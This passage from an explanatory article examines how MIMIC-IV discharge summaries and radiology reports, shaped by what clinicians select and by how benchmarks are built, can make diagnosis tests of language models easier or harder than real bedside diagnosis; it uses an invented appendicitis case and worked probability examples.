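# MIMIC-IV clinical notes as a test of diagnosis by language models: what physician-written text leaves out

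## What MIMIC-IV contains and how it is used to test diagnosis

MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a public database of de-identified medical records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which runs the project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Medical researchers use it to study treatments and to predict outcomes such as death in intensive care. More recently, researchers have also used it to test large language models. They take a real patient's record, remove the diagnosis, and check whether a model can supply it. Much of the text in these tests comes from discharge summaries, which clinicians write at the end of a hospital stay. By then they have questioned and examined the patient, seen the test results and usually settled on a diagnosis, so the model starts with evidence that someone else has already selected and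 described.

In an invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department late in the evening. She says her stomach has been bad since yesterday and blames some fish. She says it hurt all over at first but is now "more down here," and that every bump in the taxi was horrible. She mentions that her sister once had the same thing and it was a cyst. The doctor asks whether she has eaten and whether it burns when she passes water. She says she can't face food and that it doesn't burn. When he presses on the left side of her abdomen, she winces and points to the right.

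A few days later, after an operation, another doctor writes the summary. The model being tested gets this text: "___ year old woman with one day of periumbilical pain migrating to the right lower quadrant, with anorexia. No dysuria. Abdomen tender in RLQ, positive Rovsing's sign." The summary leaves out the fish, the taxi and the sister. Pain "all over" has become pain around the navel, where appendicitis classically starts. The wince has become Rovsing's sign, which medical students learn as a pointer to appendicitis. A competent doctor might make every one of these changes, but together they make the diagnosis much easier than it was when the woman first described her symptoms and was examined.

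### The database and its versions

The current version of MIMIC-IV, 3.1, was released in October 2024 and covers 2008 to 2022. It includes 364,627 patients, all of whom entered the database through the emergency department or an intensive care unit (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Of these, 141,175 have only emergency department visits on record. The other 223,452 had at least one hospital stay, with a total of 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 stays in intensive care. The developers left out anyone under 18 at the first visit, according to *MIMIC-IV*, Brown University's guide for its own researchers.

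MIMIC-IV groups its data into modules that follow the hospital's own computer systems. The hospital module holds laboratory results, microbiology cultures, orders, prescriptions and billing records, including the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes that the hospital assigns to each stay largely for billing and statistics. The intensive-care module comes from the bedside system of those units and holds infusions, fluid output, procedures and the observations that staff chart. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) is a separate, linked dataset of about 425,000 emergency stays from 2011 to 2019, with triage information and vital signs. Nearly half of these stays, 203,016 by Brown University's count, led to a hospital admission. The developers deliberately did not clean the data in the main database, so its tables keep implausible values from the hospital's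 records.

The free-text notes are released separately from the main database. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427 patients. Its latest version, 2.2, dates from January 2023. In July 2024 the developers added hospital stays from 2020 to 2022 to the main database, raising the total from 431,231 to 546,028, but they did not release notes for the added stays. There are now about six discharge summaries for every ten hospital stays, and a diagnostic test that relies on the notes uses patients from 2019 or earlier, before Covid-19 reached Boston.

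### Which notes and images are missing

MIT's documentation of the note module lists only two kinds of note, discharge summaries and radiology reports. The module lacks the daily progress notes in which doctors record what they suspect and what they have ruled out. It also lacks nursing notes, which *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research* lists among the free text for patients from 2001 to 2008 in an earlier version of the database. The module has no recordings or transcripts of conversations with patients.

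The emergency set comes closest to recording the patient's own words. MIT's *The triage table* describes 425,087 rows, one for each emergency stay, with vital signs, an urgency level from 1 to 5, a patient-reported pain score from 0 to 10, and a free-text chief complaint of at most 255 characters. A single member of staff asks the questions at triage. A pain score and a phrase such as "abd pain" contain much less than the woman in the invented case told her doctor.

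These gaps matter more because the patient's history and examination findings are mostly not recorded anywhere else in the database. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, converted the discharge summaries into tables, compared them with the structured data already in MIMIC-IV, and found no structured counterpart for the physical examination by body system. A researcher who wants to know what the doctor felt when pressing on the abdomen has only the discharge summary, which a clinician wrote after the fact.

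Linked datasets contain images and heart traces. Brown University lists 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies, taken between 2011 and 2016, and 206,488 echocardiogram studies (ultrasound of the heart) from 91,372 patients. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) released about 800,000 electrocardiograms, ten-second traces of the heart's electrical activity, from nearly 160,000 patients. Cardiologists had written reports on more than 600,000 of these traces. Gow and colleagues said the reports would be added to the note module "at a later time", but the module's current version does not include them.

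None of the datasets on Brown's list includes CT scans, MRI scans or abdominal ultrasound images. The record has only the radiologist's written reports of these, so nobody can test a model on the actual scan of a patient with abdominal pain. Linking the datasets also narrows the sample, because the chest X-rays cover only people who came through the emergency department in a six-year window. Johnson and colleagues warn that such links can bias which patients are included.

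### The parts of a discharge summary

Discharge summaries are long, and their sections follow a fairly regular order. Schwethelm and colleagues identified 24 sections, eight of which, such as the patient's name and date of birth, are entirely blank after de-identification. They extracted the other 16 for 300,720 admissions, using fixed rules where the text was regular and a language model where it was not. Three doctors checked samples against the source and estimated the accuracy at above 92% for every section they reviewed. The table shows the share of admissions in which each section contains any text.

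| Section | What it holds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Patient's sex | 100.0% |
| Services | Clinical service at discharge | 100.0% |
| Allergies | Names of allergens | 98.6% |
| Chief complaint | Main symptom, in brief | 98.5% |
| Major procedures | Operations and other interventions | 53.1% |
| History of present illness | Narrative of events before admission | 98.6% |
| Past medical history | Earlier conditions and interventions, family history | 96.5% |
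| Medications on admission | Drugs the patient took at home | 91.5% |
| Physical examination | Vital signs and findings by body system | 98.0% |
| Pertinent results | Selected laboratory, imaging and other findings | 80.3% |
| Brief hospital course | Narrative of the stay and its treatment | 88.8% |
| Discharge medications | Prescriptions on leaving | 95.1% |
| Discharge disposition | Where the patient went | 100.0% |
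| Discharge diagnosis | Diagnoses, often split into primary and secondary | 98.9% |
| Discharge condition | Mental and physical state on leaving | 99.8% |
| Discharge instructions | Advice and follow-up | 97.0% |

A section counts as covered if it contains any text. Pertinent results, for example, can be one line about a negative culture or several pages of laboratory output. The percentages also describe the better-kept notes, because Schwethelm and colleagues had excluded about 31,000 summaries that were of the wrong type, oddly formatted or badly incomplete.

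The most important section for diagnosis is the history of present illness (HPI), where the clinician describes how the current illness developed. Nearly every test begins with it. A summary can include physical examinations from both admission and discharge, so test-builders have to separate the findings the doctor had while deciding from later ones. They also have to leave out the hospital course and the discharge diagnosis, which come after the decision and would reveal the answer to the model.

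### Three underscores

United States privacy law requires hospitals to remove identifying details before sharing records in this way. Johnson and colleagues ran two detectors on the notes, one a set of hand-written rules and the other a neural network, and replaced whatever either one flagged with three underscores, "___". Earlier work had found that the method caught 99.9% of identifying items in radiology reports, and a manual check of discharge summaries found none left.

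Removing everything that either of two detectors flags is the cautious choice for privacy, but it combines the false alarms of both. Schwethelm and colleagues report that the process also removed clinical terms that identify nobody, and parts of section headings. A heading that now reads "Discharge ___" could introduce the patient's condition or the place the patient went. Their program resolved most such cases from the usual order of the sections, and people read and settled the remaining 5,461. Diseases and signs named after people are probably at particular risk. The invented patient's summary, for example, could easily have reached the model with "positive ___ sign" in it.

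The notes also lack some information about time. In the tables, the developers shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, into the years 2100 to 2200, which preserves the interval between two blood tests. In the notes, they deleted explicit dates and times. A model can still use phrases such as "three years ago" or "since yesterday" to work out when something happened, but it can't date the fever from "on ___ she developed a fever." The developers also removed the social history section, which can describe a patient's drinking. This omission matters in a case of pancreatitis, which alcohol often causes.

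### Why researchers use it

MIMIC-IV is useful for testing diagnosis mainly because its patients are real. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) contrast their MIMIC-IV cases with the licensing-exam questions and case challenges usually used to test medical models. Those tests supply all the necessary facts at the start and list possible answers. A hospital record mixes normal results with abnormal ones and old illnesses with new ones, and it has no list of options.

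MIMIC-IV is also large enough to supply many cases of a few diseases. Hager and colleagues drew 2,400 patients with just four abdominal diseases from it for their benchmark, MIMIC-CDM (clinical decision-making). Schwethelm and colleagues drew 10,000 cases with 19 different diagnoses. Few other collections of clinical text could support that, partly because de-identifying notes is slow and expensive. Johnson and colleagues set out to remove that barrier.

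Access is controlled but open to researchers anywhere. The files are on PhysioNet, a medical data repository that MIT researchers maintain. Applicants must get credentialed status on the site, complete a course in human subjects research, and sign a data use agreement. In June, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of significant delays in reviewing applications after staffing changes. Shared access lets different groups test different models on the same patients, which is seldom possible with a hospital's private records. The main database's page on PhysioNet lists 5,673 publications that cite it.

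The agreement also requires researchers to treat any dataset they derive from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet under the same terms. It restricts which commercial models may receive the text. Because access requires registration, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, think it unlikely that the language models they tested had already seen the notes in training, though they could not rule it out. A stronger safeguard is the internal test set of 15,748 patients that the developers of MIMIC-IV withdrew from the public files in November 2022.

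### Two ways to set the test

Hager and colleagues built two tests from their 2,400 patients, and most later work follows one design or the other.

In the full-information setting, the model receives the history of present illness, the physical examination, the laboratory results and the text of the imaging reports all at once, then names a diagnosis. Schwethelm and colleagues compare this to the work of a second reader, who interprets evidence that the treating clinicians have already selected and collected. For the woman with abdominal pain, the model would get the paragraph above, her white-cell count and the description of her CT scan.

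In the information-gathering setting, the model starts with little information, usually only the patient's history, and must request the rest, such as an examination, a blood test or a scan. After each request, a program returns the matching part of the patient's record, or marks the test as unavailable if the hospital never did it. The model decides when it has enough information to give a diagnosis. Versions of this setting differ in how precise the requests must be. In MIMIC-CDM, a request for the physical examination returns its full text, while the benchmark of Schwethelm and colleagues requires the model to name the body system to be examined.

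Ferber and colleagues withhold the history too. Their system, MIRA, has to obtain it by questioning a second language model that plays the patient and answers from the written HPI. MIRA can also choose among more than 85,000 options, including tests, drugs and procedures, across 11 tools.

The information-gathering setting is closer to a doctor's work because it tests what a model asks for and when it stops, but it brings the model no closer to the patient. A model that sensibly asks to examine the woman's abdomen gets back "positive Rovsing's sign", which is the doctor's interpretation of her wince, and the HPI it started from already left out the fish and the taxi.

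### Clinician filtering and benchmark curation

Two groups change the text before a model reads it. In clinician filtering, the clinicians who write the record select, interpret and reword facts while caring for the patient, mostly for the next doctor's benefit and not to test models. In benchmark curation, researchers later cut, mask and choose records to build the test.

To build MIMIC-CDM, Hager and colleagues picked patients by ICD code and checked the discharge diagnoses by hand. They dropped patients whose history already named the disease. They kept only the findings part of each radiology report, because other parts often contained the radiologist's diagnosis, and they replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with three underscores. As a result, "___" in the MIMIC-CDM text can stand for the diagnosis as well as for a deleted name or date.

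The physician's filtering and the way the test is built can push a score in opposite directions. Filtering probably makes most cases easier, since the writer tends to keep what fits the diagnosis, though it can also drop a clue that a better model would have used. Masking the diagnosis makes a case harder. Choosing only patients with one of four diseases makes the set cover a narrower range than an emergency department does, which may raise the score of a model that happens to be good at those four.

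The researchers' curation is also easier to check than the doctors' filtering. Researchers describe their steps in print and often publish the code, so a sceptic can go back to the notes, undo one and run the test again. But MIMIC-IV has no transcript or earlier note to compare with the discharge summary, so nobody can work out from the database alone which of a patient's remarks the doctor heard and left out.

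## How a discharge summary selects and interprets what happened

For several hours after the invented woman with abdominal pain arrives, nobody knows what is wrong with her. A triage nurse types "abd pain" and a pain score of 7. The emergency doctor hears about the fish, and then about two loose stools that afternoon, and thinks first of food poisoning. The sister's cyst makes him think of the ovaries. Her abdomen is soft and only a little tender on the right. Two hours later a surgeon presses in the same place, and the muscles tighten under her hand. The woman's white cell count is high, but she also has a few white cells in her urine, which might mean a bladder infection. A CT scan shows a swollen appendix and a small cyst on one ovary. The surgeons remove the appendix before dawn. The woman has a fever the next day, but it settles, and she goes home on the third day.

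A junior doctor on the surgical ward writes the discharge summary. The doctor was not there that night and works from the notes of staff who were. The table shows four sections of the summary next to the events they cover.

| Section | What happened | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | Pain "all over", later "more down here"; fish; two loose stools; a sister with a cyst; no wish to eat | One day of periumbilical pain migrating to the right lower quadrant, with anorexia. No dysuria. |
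| Physical examination | Soft abdomen, mild tenderness, a wince; two hours later, tight muscles | Abdomen tender in RLQ, positive Rovsing's sign |
| Pertinent results | White cells raised in the blood, a few in the urine; swollen appendix and ovarian cyst on CT | Raised white-cell count; CT with dilated appendix |
| Brief hospital course | Food poisoning suspected, then ovary or appendix; a scan to decide; an operation; a day of fever | Presented with acute appendicitis, underwent uncomplicated appendectomy |

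A surgeon would call the right-hand column a good summary because it is short and the next doctor to see the woman can act on it. But it contains almost nothing that would make a reader doubt the diagnosis, though the emergency doctor had many reasons to. A reader might look for those hours of doubt in the hospital course, but here it opens with the diagnosis. Hospital courses are usually brief. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 564 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hospital course across 270,033 MIMIC-IV notes, compared with 2,267 in the rest of the note.

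### Choosing, translating, ordering and knowing the outcome

Clinicians choose which facts to record, translate the patient's words into medical terms and arrange the facts as a story. By the time they write the discharge summary, they also know how the hospital stay turned out.

Most of the findings missing from the summary pointed to other diagnoses. The loose stools suggested food poisoning, the white cells in the urine a bladder infection, and the cyst on the scan an ovarian problem. The doctor who wrote the summary also chose which details to keep. She included "no dysuria" (no burning during urination) because burning would suggest a urinary infection. Doctors call such a detail a pertinent negative. A reader can infer from it that someone considered a urinary infection and set it aside, while the emergency doctor had to think of the question himself.

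Putting a case into medical terms changes the content as well as the vocabulary. "It hurt all over" and "periumbilical pain" don't mean the same thing. "Positive Rovsing's sign" combines the doctor's action, the patient's reaction, and a judgement that the reaction was significant. Another doctor might have attributed the patient's wince to cold hands. Textbooks use the same medical terms, which probably appear beside the word "appendicitis" thousands of times in a language model's training data.

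The patient began her account with the fish because she thought it had caused the pain, and she mentioned only late and briefly that the pain had moved. In the discharge summary, the pain starts at the navel, moves, and is followed by loss of appetite, which is close to the order medical students learn. She may have lost her appetite first, but nobody asked.

A doctor writing a note at midnight, before the diagnosis is known, selects, rewords and orders what the patient said, but has to allow for being wrong. The junior doctor who writes the discharge summary already knows, for example, that the surgeons removed a swollen appendix. If they had found a twisted ovary instead, the first line would probably mention that the patient's sister had a cyst, and the pain might still be described as "diffuse". Whether a remark is kept in the summary therefore depends partly on the diagnosis, which the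 model has to work out.

Schwethelm and colleagues built a test dataset from these notes and acknowledge its limits. They write that discharge summaries reflect what clinicians chose to include in retrospect and may contain text copied from earlier encounters. The summaries may also leave out distracting observations, competing hypotheses and the uncertainty present during care. Schwethelm and colleagues base this caution on knowledge of how hospitals work and did not measure how often any of these problems occurs.

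### Notes compared with recordings of the visit

The measurements come from other settings, where researchers could compare the conversation with the note. In the best known of these studies, actors trained as patients used hidden recorders at ordinary appointments with doctors in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with the recordings. They counted 636 errors, and 90% of the notes had at least one. In 455 cases, more than four per note, the doctor had left out something that took place. In the other 181, the note included a finding that had no basis in the visit. Billing may explain some of these unsupported findings, since US doctors' fees depend partly on what they document. Compared with the recorded visits, 21 notes justified a higher charge and four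 justified a lower one. Weiner and colleagues caution that the exact rates may not hold outside a small group of VA doctors.

The actors worked from four scripts, so they could not show what real patients bring up unprompted. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024; a different Weiner) filmed 49 real primary care visits with 11 VA clinicians for *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, and separated the subjects that patients raised from those that clinicians raised. Only 15 of the 49 notes fully covered the medical issues that patients raised, while 24 covered those that clinicians raised. For psychological and social issues, 22 notes covered what patients raised and 45 covered what clinicians raised. This suggests that the note was likely to omit the fish because the patient was the one who mentioned it. The sample is small, though, and routine primary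 care visits often involve several long-standing problems at once.

Older studies also found more omissions than inventions. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* gathered four comparisons of medical records with observation, audio recordings or the accounts of trained patients. In two of them, the records included a median of 60% and 83% of the actions that clinicians had carried out. When clinicians had not done something, the records correctly left it out 90% and 97% of the time. Coverage varied a lot by action. In one comparison, doctors had recorded 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of their advice to stop smoking.

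This evidence comes from outpatient care, but MIMIC-IV's notes come from hospital stays. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 bedside visits by surgical teams to 78 patients at two Australian hospitals. An experienced clinician sorted everything the teams discussed by importance, classing a point as major if omitting it could harm the patient or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of the 1,230 major points correctly, recorded 4.1% incorrectly and omitted 28.3%. One patient told the team "I still feel nauseous", but the note for that visit reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Interns took the notes, and their individual accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, with no difference by length of experience. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so ordinary notes may be less accurate.

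Treloar and colleagues' example of a minor point was the reasoning that doctors speak aloud on the way to a decision, as opposed to the decision itself. The notes they studied lacked 40.6% of minor points. A surgeon's bedside remark that the cause could still be the ovary is the kind of point interns most often leave out. If the intern omits it, a discharge summary written days later draws on notes that never contained it.

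Almost every patient with an abdominal emergency in MIMIC-IV came through an emergency department. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine trainee emergency doctors with observations and audio recordings of 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals. Observers could confirm 38.5% of the body systems documented in the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms from the whole body, and 53.2% of those documented in the physical examination. Much of the gap in the symptom review arose because doctors had added to 97 of 177 notes that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. The doctors believed the study was about how they used their time, and three of the original twelve withdrew their data on learning its real purpose.

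Unconfirmed normal findings affect a model differently from omissions. A model that reads "ears normal, no rash, no cough" cannot tell whether the doctor checked or just clicked on a template. If the illness is in the abdomen, these entries do little harm and may even help, since they appear to rule out other explanations. But if the illness is in a part of the body that the doctor recorded as normal without examining, the note will steer the model away from it.

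### Copied text

Electronic records let a doctor paste yesterday's note into today's and edit it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplicated text in 104 million notes on nearly two million patients of the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words already present in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and that the share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Slightly over half of the duplicated text came from the same author and the rest from someone else. The count missed paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher, although shared templates account for some of the overlap between authors.

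The closest measurement of repeated text to MIMIC-IV comes from its predecessor, MIMIC-III. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) compared each note with the previous note of the same type from the same stay, using MIMIC-III and the records of stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London. The average overlap was 43% to 65%, depending on the hospital and on whether the measure used matching words or similar meaning. Admission notes by resident physicians in MIMIC-III were 97% to 98% redundant, while one type of nursing note had almost no overlap. Searle and colleagues point out that repetition can carry information, as when a symptom persists. These averages are not specific to discharge summaries.

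Copying affects a test of diagnosis in two ways. It can carry an early mistake from note to note until the mistake looks like a well-supported fact. If the emergency doctor had typed "left" for "right", the summary could have the pain on the left. Copying can also reduce the influence of hindsight. When the junior doctor pastes the history of present illness from the admission note, the summary begins with text written before the operation. Whoever wrote it may already have been fairly sure about the appendix, especially if the scan was back, but did not yet know what the surgeons would find. A single discharge summary can therefore contain sentences from several stages of the case, without showing which stage each came from.

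### Mistakes that patients find, and a check within MIMIC-IV

Patients can sometimes compare the record with what they remember. In 2017, three US health systems, including Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC-IV, asked patients who could read their outpatient notes online whether they had ever found a mistake. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 22,889 people who had read at least one note. Of these, 21.1% had found what they thought was a mistake, and 42.3% of that group considered it serious. Among the 11,911 Beth Israel Deaconess patients, 24% had found what they thought was a mistake.

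Of 356 very serious mistakes that patients described in enough detail to classify, 27.5% concerned a diagnosis and 23.9% the medical history. One patient, a pianist who had made the appointment because of hand pain, read in the note that there was none. These mistakes are patient-reported, and patients can be wrong about what a doctor found. Only 21.7% of those invited replied, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. The survey also covered outpatient notes, which MIMIC-IV does not contain. But it involved the same hospital in the same period, and its doctors probably did not write far more accurately on the wards.

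A discharge summary in MIMIC-IV can describe the same events twice, once in the brief hospital course and again in the plain-language instructions to the patient at the end. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two final-year medical students checked 100 sets of these instructions against the hospital course and marked 286 facts that it did not support, including 52 medical conditions and 35 details of timing. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which reuses the annotations, reports that the unsupported passages make up 7.33% of the text. The marking was partly a matter of judgement, since the students had independently agreed on only about half of the final annotations.

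Most of these unsupported facts are probably true. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* that the doctor may have known something that nobody wrote down or that was recorded elsewhere. The number of them is therefore better evidence of what hospital courses leave out than of what doctors get wrong.

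### How much a written finding is worth

Selection can raise a test score even if every sentence in the note is true. The reason is that a reader of the note learns two things: that the patient had a finding, and that a doctor thought it worth writing down. If doctors write a finding down more often in patients who have the disease, the writing is evidence too. For a truthful note, Bayes' rule gives:

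posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the finding × [P(written | finding, disease) / P(written | finding, no disease)]

Odds are the number of patients with the disease relative to the number without it, so odds of 1:3 mean a probability of 25%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The term in brackets compares how often doctors record the finding in each group when it is present.

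Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people come in with abdominal pain and 100 of them have appendicitis. A certain sign is present in 60 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 300, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Half of the 120 people with the sign have appendicitis, so finding it at the bedside raises the probability of appendicitis from 25% to 50%. Now suppose that doctors record the sign for 90% of the patients with appendicitis who have it, but for only 45% of the other patients who have it, because in them it came to seem unimportant. The sign then appears in the notes of 54 patients with appendicitis and 27 without, so 67% of the patients whose notes mention it have appendicitis.

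A model that answers "appendicitis" whenever a note records the sign will be right in 67% of these notes, while the same rule would be right half the time at the bedside. The difference comes from the doctors' judgement about what to record, not from better reasoning by the model. If the same recording habit applied independently to three signs, it would multiply the odds of appendicitis by eight.

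A finding's absence from a note can also change the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that loose stools occur in 20% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of the others, and that doctors record them in 30% of the appendicitis patients who have them and 90% of the other patients who do. Knowing that a patient has loose stools lowers the probability of appendicitis from 25% to 14%, but a note that doesn't mention them raises it to 33%. The woman in the invented case had loose stools that her summary doesn't mention, so her note makes appendicitis look more likely, while the full facts would make it look less likely.

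Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study when a reader can safely ignore how a fact came to be reported. They refer to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, although the two closed doors look equally good, because the host's choice depended on where the prize was. A reader can safely ignore the rule behind a report only under a condition called coarsening at random. Roughly, the chance of getting that report must be the same in every situation that fits it. The bracket in the formula above then equals 1. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather infrequently.

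Selective recording has been measured in British general practice, where doctors record symptoms either with a code from a fixed list or in a free-text comment, and researchers usually see only the codes. Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016), in *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*, searched the comments of 4,915 patients in the year before a diagnosis of bladder cancer, and of 21,718 similar patients without it. When patients had visible blood in the urine, doctors had coded it for 82% of those with cancer and 58% of those without, a ratio of about 1.4, and had mentioned it only in comments for the rest. The estimated chance of bladder cancer in a patient with this symptom was 4.0% from codes alone and 2.9% with the comments included, and the odds differ by the same factor of 1.4. For jaundice and pancreatic cancer the difference in coding was larger, and the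 estimated risk was 12.8% from codes alone and 6.3% with the comments.

The results match the formula closely, but the setting differs from MIMIC-IV. Price and colleagues compared coded facts with facts in comments, so the doctors had written all of them down somewhere. Those doctors could also only suspect the diagnosis, whereas someone writing a discharge summary usually knows it, which would tend to make the bracket larger. Nobody can calculate the bracket for MIMIC-IV, because that would require a count of the findings that doctors saw but left out.

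### Selection as a clinical skill

Many doctors would object to treating selection as contamination. Deciding which details don't matter is part of their job, and they often rely on other people's summaries. A surgeon on call at night may have to decide whether to come in based on a colleague's three-sentence account. A model that reads such accounts well could be useful to that surgeon.

There is also evidence that doctors document examinations more accurately when they are relevant to the patient's complaint. When patients in the study by Berdahl and colleagues had abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm the documented examination of that region in only 3 of 55 cases. For the same patients, they failed to confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The abdominal findings used to diagnose appendicitis are therefore likely to be among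 the most reliable in the note, at least as evidence that someone examined the abdomen. The study did not test whether doctors interpreted those findings correctly.

The objection is right that selecting the relevant facts is a valuable skill, but in a MIMIC-IV test a doctor has already done the selecting for the model. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model would have asked if the pain had moved, or whether the fish would have distracted it.

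Selection doesn't always help the model. The notes in Treloar and colleagues' study lacked more than a quarter of the major points. Price and colleagues found that the bias reversed when a symptom had no established link to the cancer. When patients had blood in their urine, doctors left it uncoded for 49% of those who turned out to have pancreatic cancer, against 38% of those without cancer. The bracket is then below 1, and the record understates any connection between the symptom and the cancer. Price and colleagues describe doctors as filtering the record in favour of associations they already know.

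Writing a discharge summary therefore probably makes a textbook case easier to diagnose, and may make an unusual one harder. Crohn's disease, for example, can inflame the end of the small bowel, beside the appendix, and feel much like appendicitis. If the woman had had Crohn's disease and the surgeons had missed it, her two loose stools would have been a clue, but no model could have found them in her summary.

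## Test results that reach the model as another clinician's words

The summary of the woman with abdominal pain includes her own account, a CT finding of a dilated appendix, a positive Rovsing's sign and a raised white-cell count. A radiologist identified the dilated appendix on the scan. A doctor pressed on her abdomen and interpreted her wince. A machine counted the white cells, and clinicians only decided to order the count and to mention it. A model reading the summary therefore receives the results of a good deal of skilled interpretation for the scan and the abdominal exam, but very little for the blood test.

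### The parts of a radiology report

A radiology report has three main parts. The table shows what they might contain for the woman's CT scan.

| Part | Who supplies it, and when | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The doctor who orders the scan, before it happens | Right lower quadrant pain, evaluate for appendicitis |
| Findings | The radiologist, while reading the images | Appendix dilated to 12 mm, with hazy fat around it. 2 cm cyst on the left ovary. Gallbladder normal. |
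| Impression | The radiologist, after reading the images | Acute appendicitis |

An impression like this one would make the test trivial, so Hager and colleagues kept only the findings. Their set has 5,959 reports, including 1,836 of abdominal CT scans and 1,325 of abdominal ultrasounds.

The findings come from MIMIC-IV's radiology reports, not from the discharge summary, so they can include details the summary left out. In the woman's case, they include the ovarian cyst. A radiologist writes before anyone operates and describes most of what is visible on a scan, whether or not it explains the pain.

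### What the findings leave to work out

Even without the impression, the findings usually come close to naming appendicitis. Of 957 reports for appendicitis patients, Hager and colleagues counted 791 (82.7%) that directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. These reports also seldom described other abdominal problems that could distract a model. Hager and colleagues think this is the most likely reason all three models in their information-gathering test did best on appendicitis.

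A model that reads "dilated appendix" needs only one step of textbook knowledge to reach "appendicitis". The radiologist has already done the harder part by following the bowel through a stack of images, finding a tube a few millimetres wide, telling it apart from the loops around it and deciding that it was too wide. The other 166 reports presumably leave the model more to do, though some may describe an inflamed appendix in different words.

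For other diseases, such as cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), the text does test some medical inference. Many people have gallstones without inflammation, so a report that mentions stones doesn't show whether a patient has cholecystitis. In Hager and colleagues' comparison with doctors, Meditron, a medically trained version of Llama 2, answered "gallstones" for most of the cholecystitis patients, missing the inflammation.

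Masking the name of the disease, as in MIMIC-CDM, removes only part of what a report reveals about it. In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) trained small classifiers on 15,000 chest X-ray examinations to predict five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that read the report's findings and impression sections scored 0.979. After the names of the five findings, their synonyms and some descriptive phrases were deleted, the score was still 0.973.

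Those scores are inflated because a program extracted the correct answers from the same report text. MIMIC-CDM takes its answers from the discharge diagnosis, which is less directly tied to the report, although the scan often determines that diagnosis too. The result on masking probably still applies to MIMIC-CDM, because radiologists describe a disease by its location, size, severity and change over time, and masking a list of words removes little of that description.

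### The referring doctor's suspicion

The indication is the only part of the report written before anyone has looked at the images. It can still be very informative, because it records what the referring doctor was worried about. In Shahid and Iqbal's study, classifiers that read only the indication scored 0.749, while classifiers that saw two X-ray images scored 0.694. The indications for the 1,349 test examinations contained only seven mentions of a target finding, and deleting such words made almost no difference. The useful information was in the context. For example, a patient whose X-ray is a follow-up for heart failure is fairly likely to have fluid in the lungs.

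Shahid and Iqbal's findings show that a doctor's reason for ordering a test can predict its result well. They don't show that one line from the referring doctor is more informative than an X-ray, because the image network they used was trained on everyday photographs and not adapted to X-rays. A better reader would get much more from the same images.

For the woman with abdominal pain, the indication would reveal even more, since it names appendicitis. The doctor wrote it before the diagnosis, so it isn't leakage in the strict sense, but a model that reads it gets the emergency doctor's best guess before working through the case.

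MIMIC-CDM leaves out the indication, but the reports probably still reflect it. A radiologist asked about appendicitis, for example, is likely to have described the appendix with particular care. The type of scan is also a clue. MIMIC-CDM has 227 reports of MRCP, a scan of the bile and pancreatic ducts that doctors mostly order when they already suspect a problem there.

### Models that read the scan themselves

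MIMIC-IV has no CT images, so a comparison of scan and report has to use other patients. Two studies come close to making this comparison, one of them unintentionally.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested models on 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received the history, the blood results, the scans and pictures of the radiologists' reports. While reviewing disputed cases, the researchers found they had shrunk the reports to 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. They reran the cases with legible reports and compared the two sets of answers.

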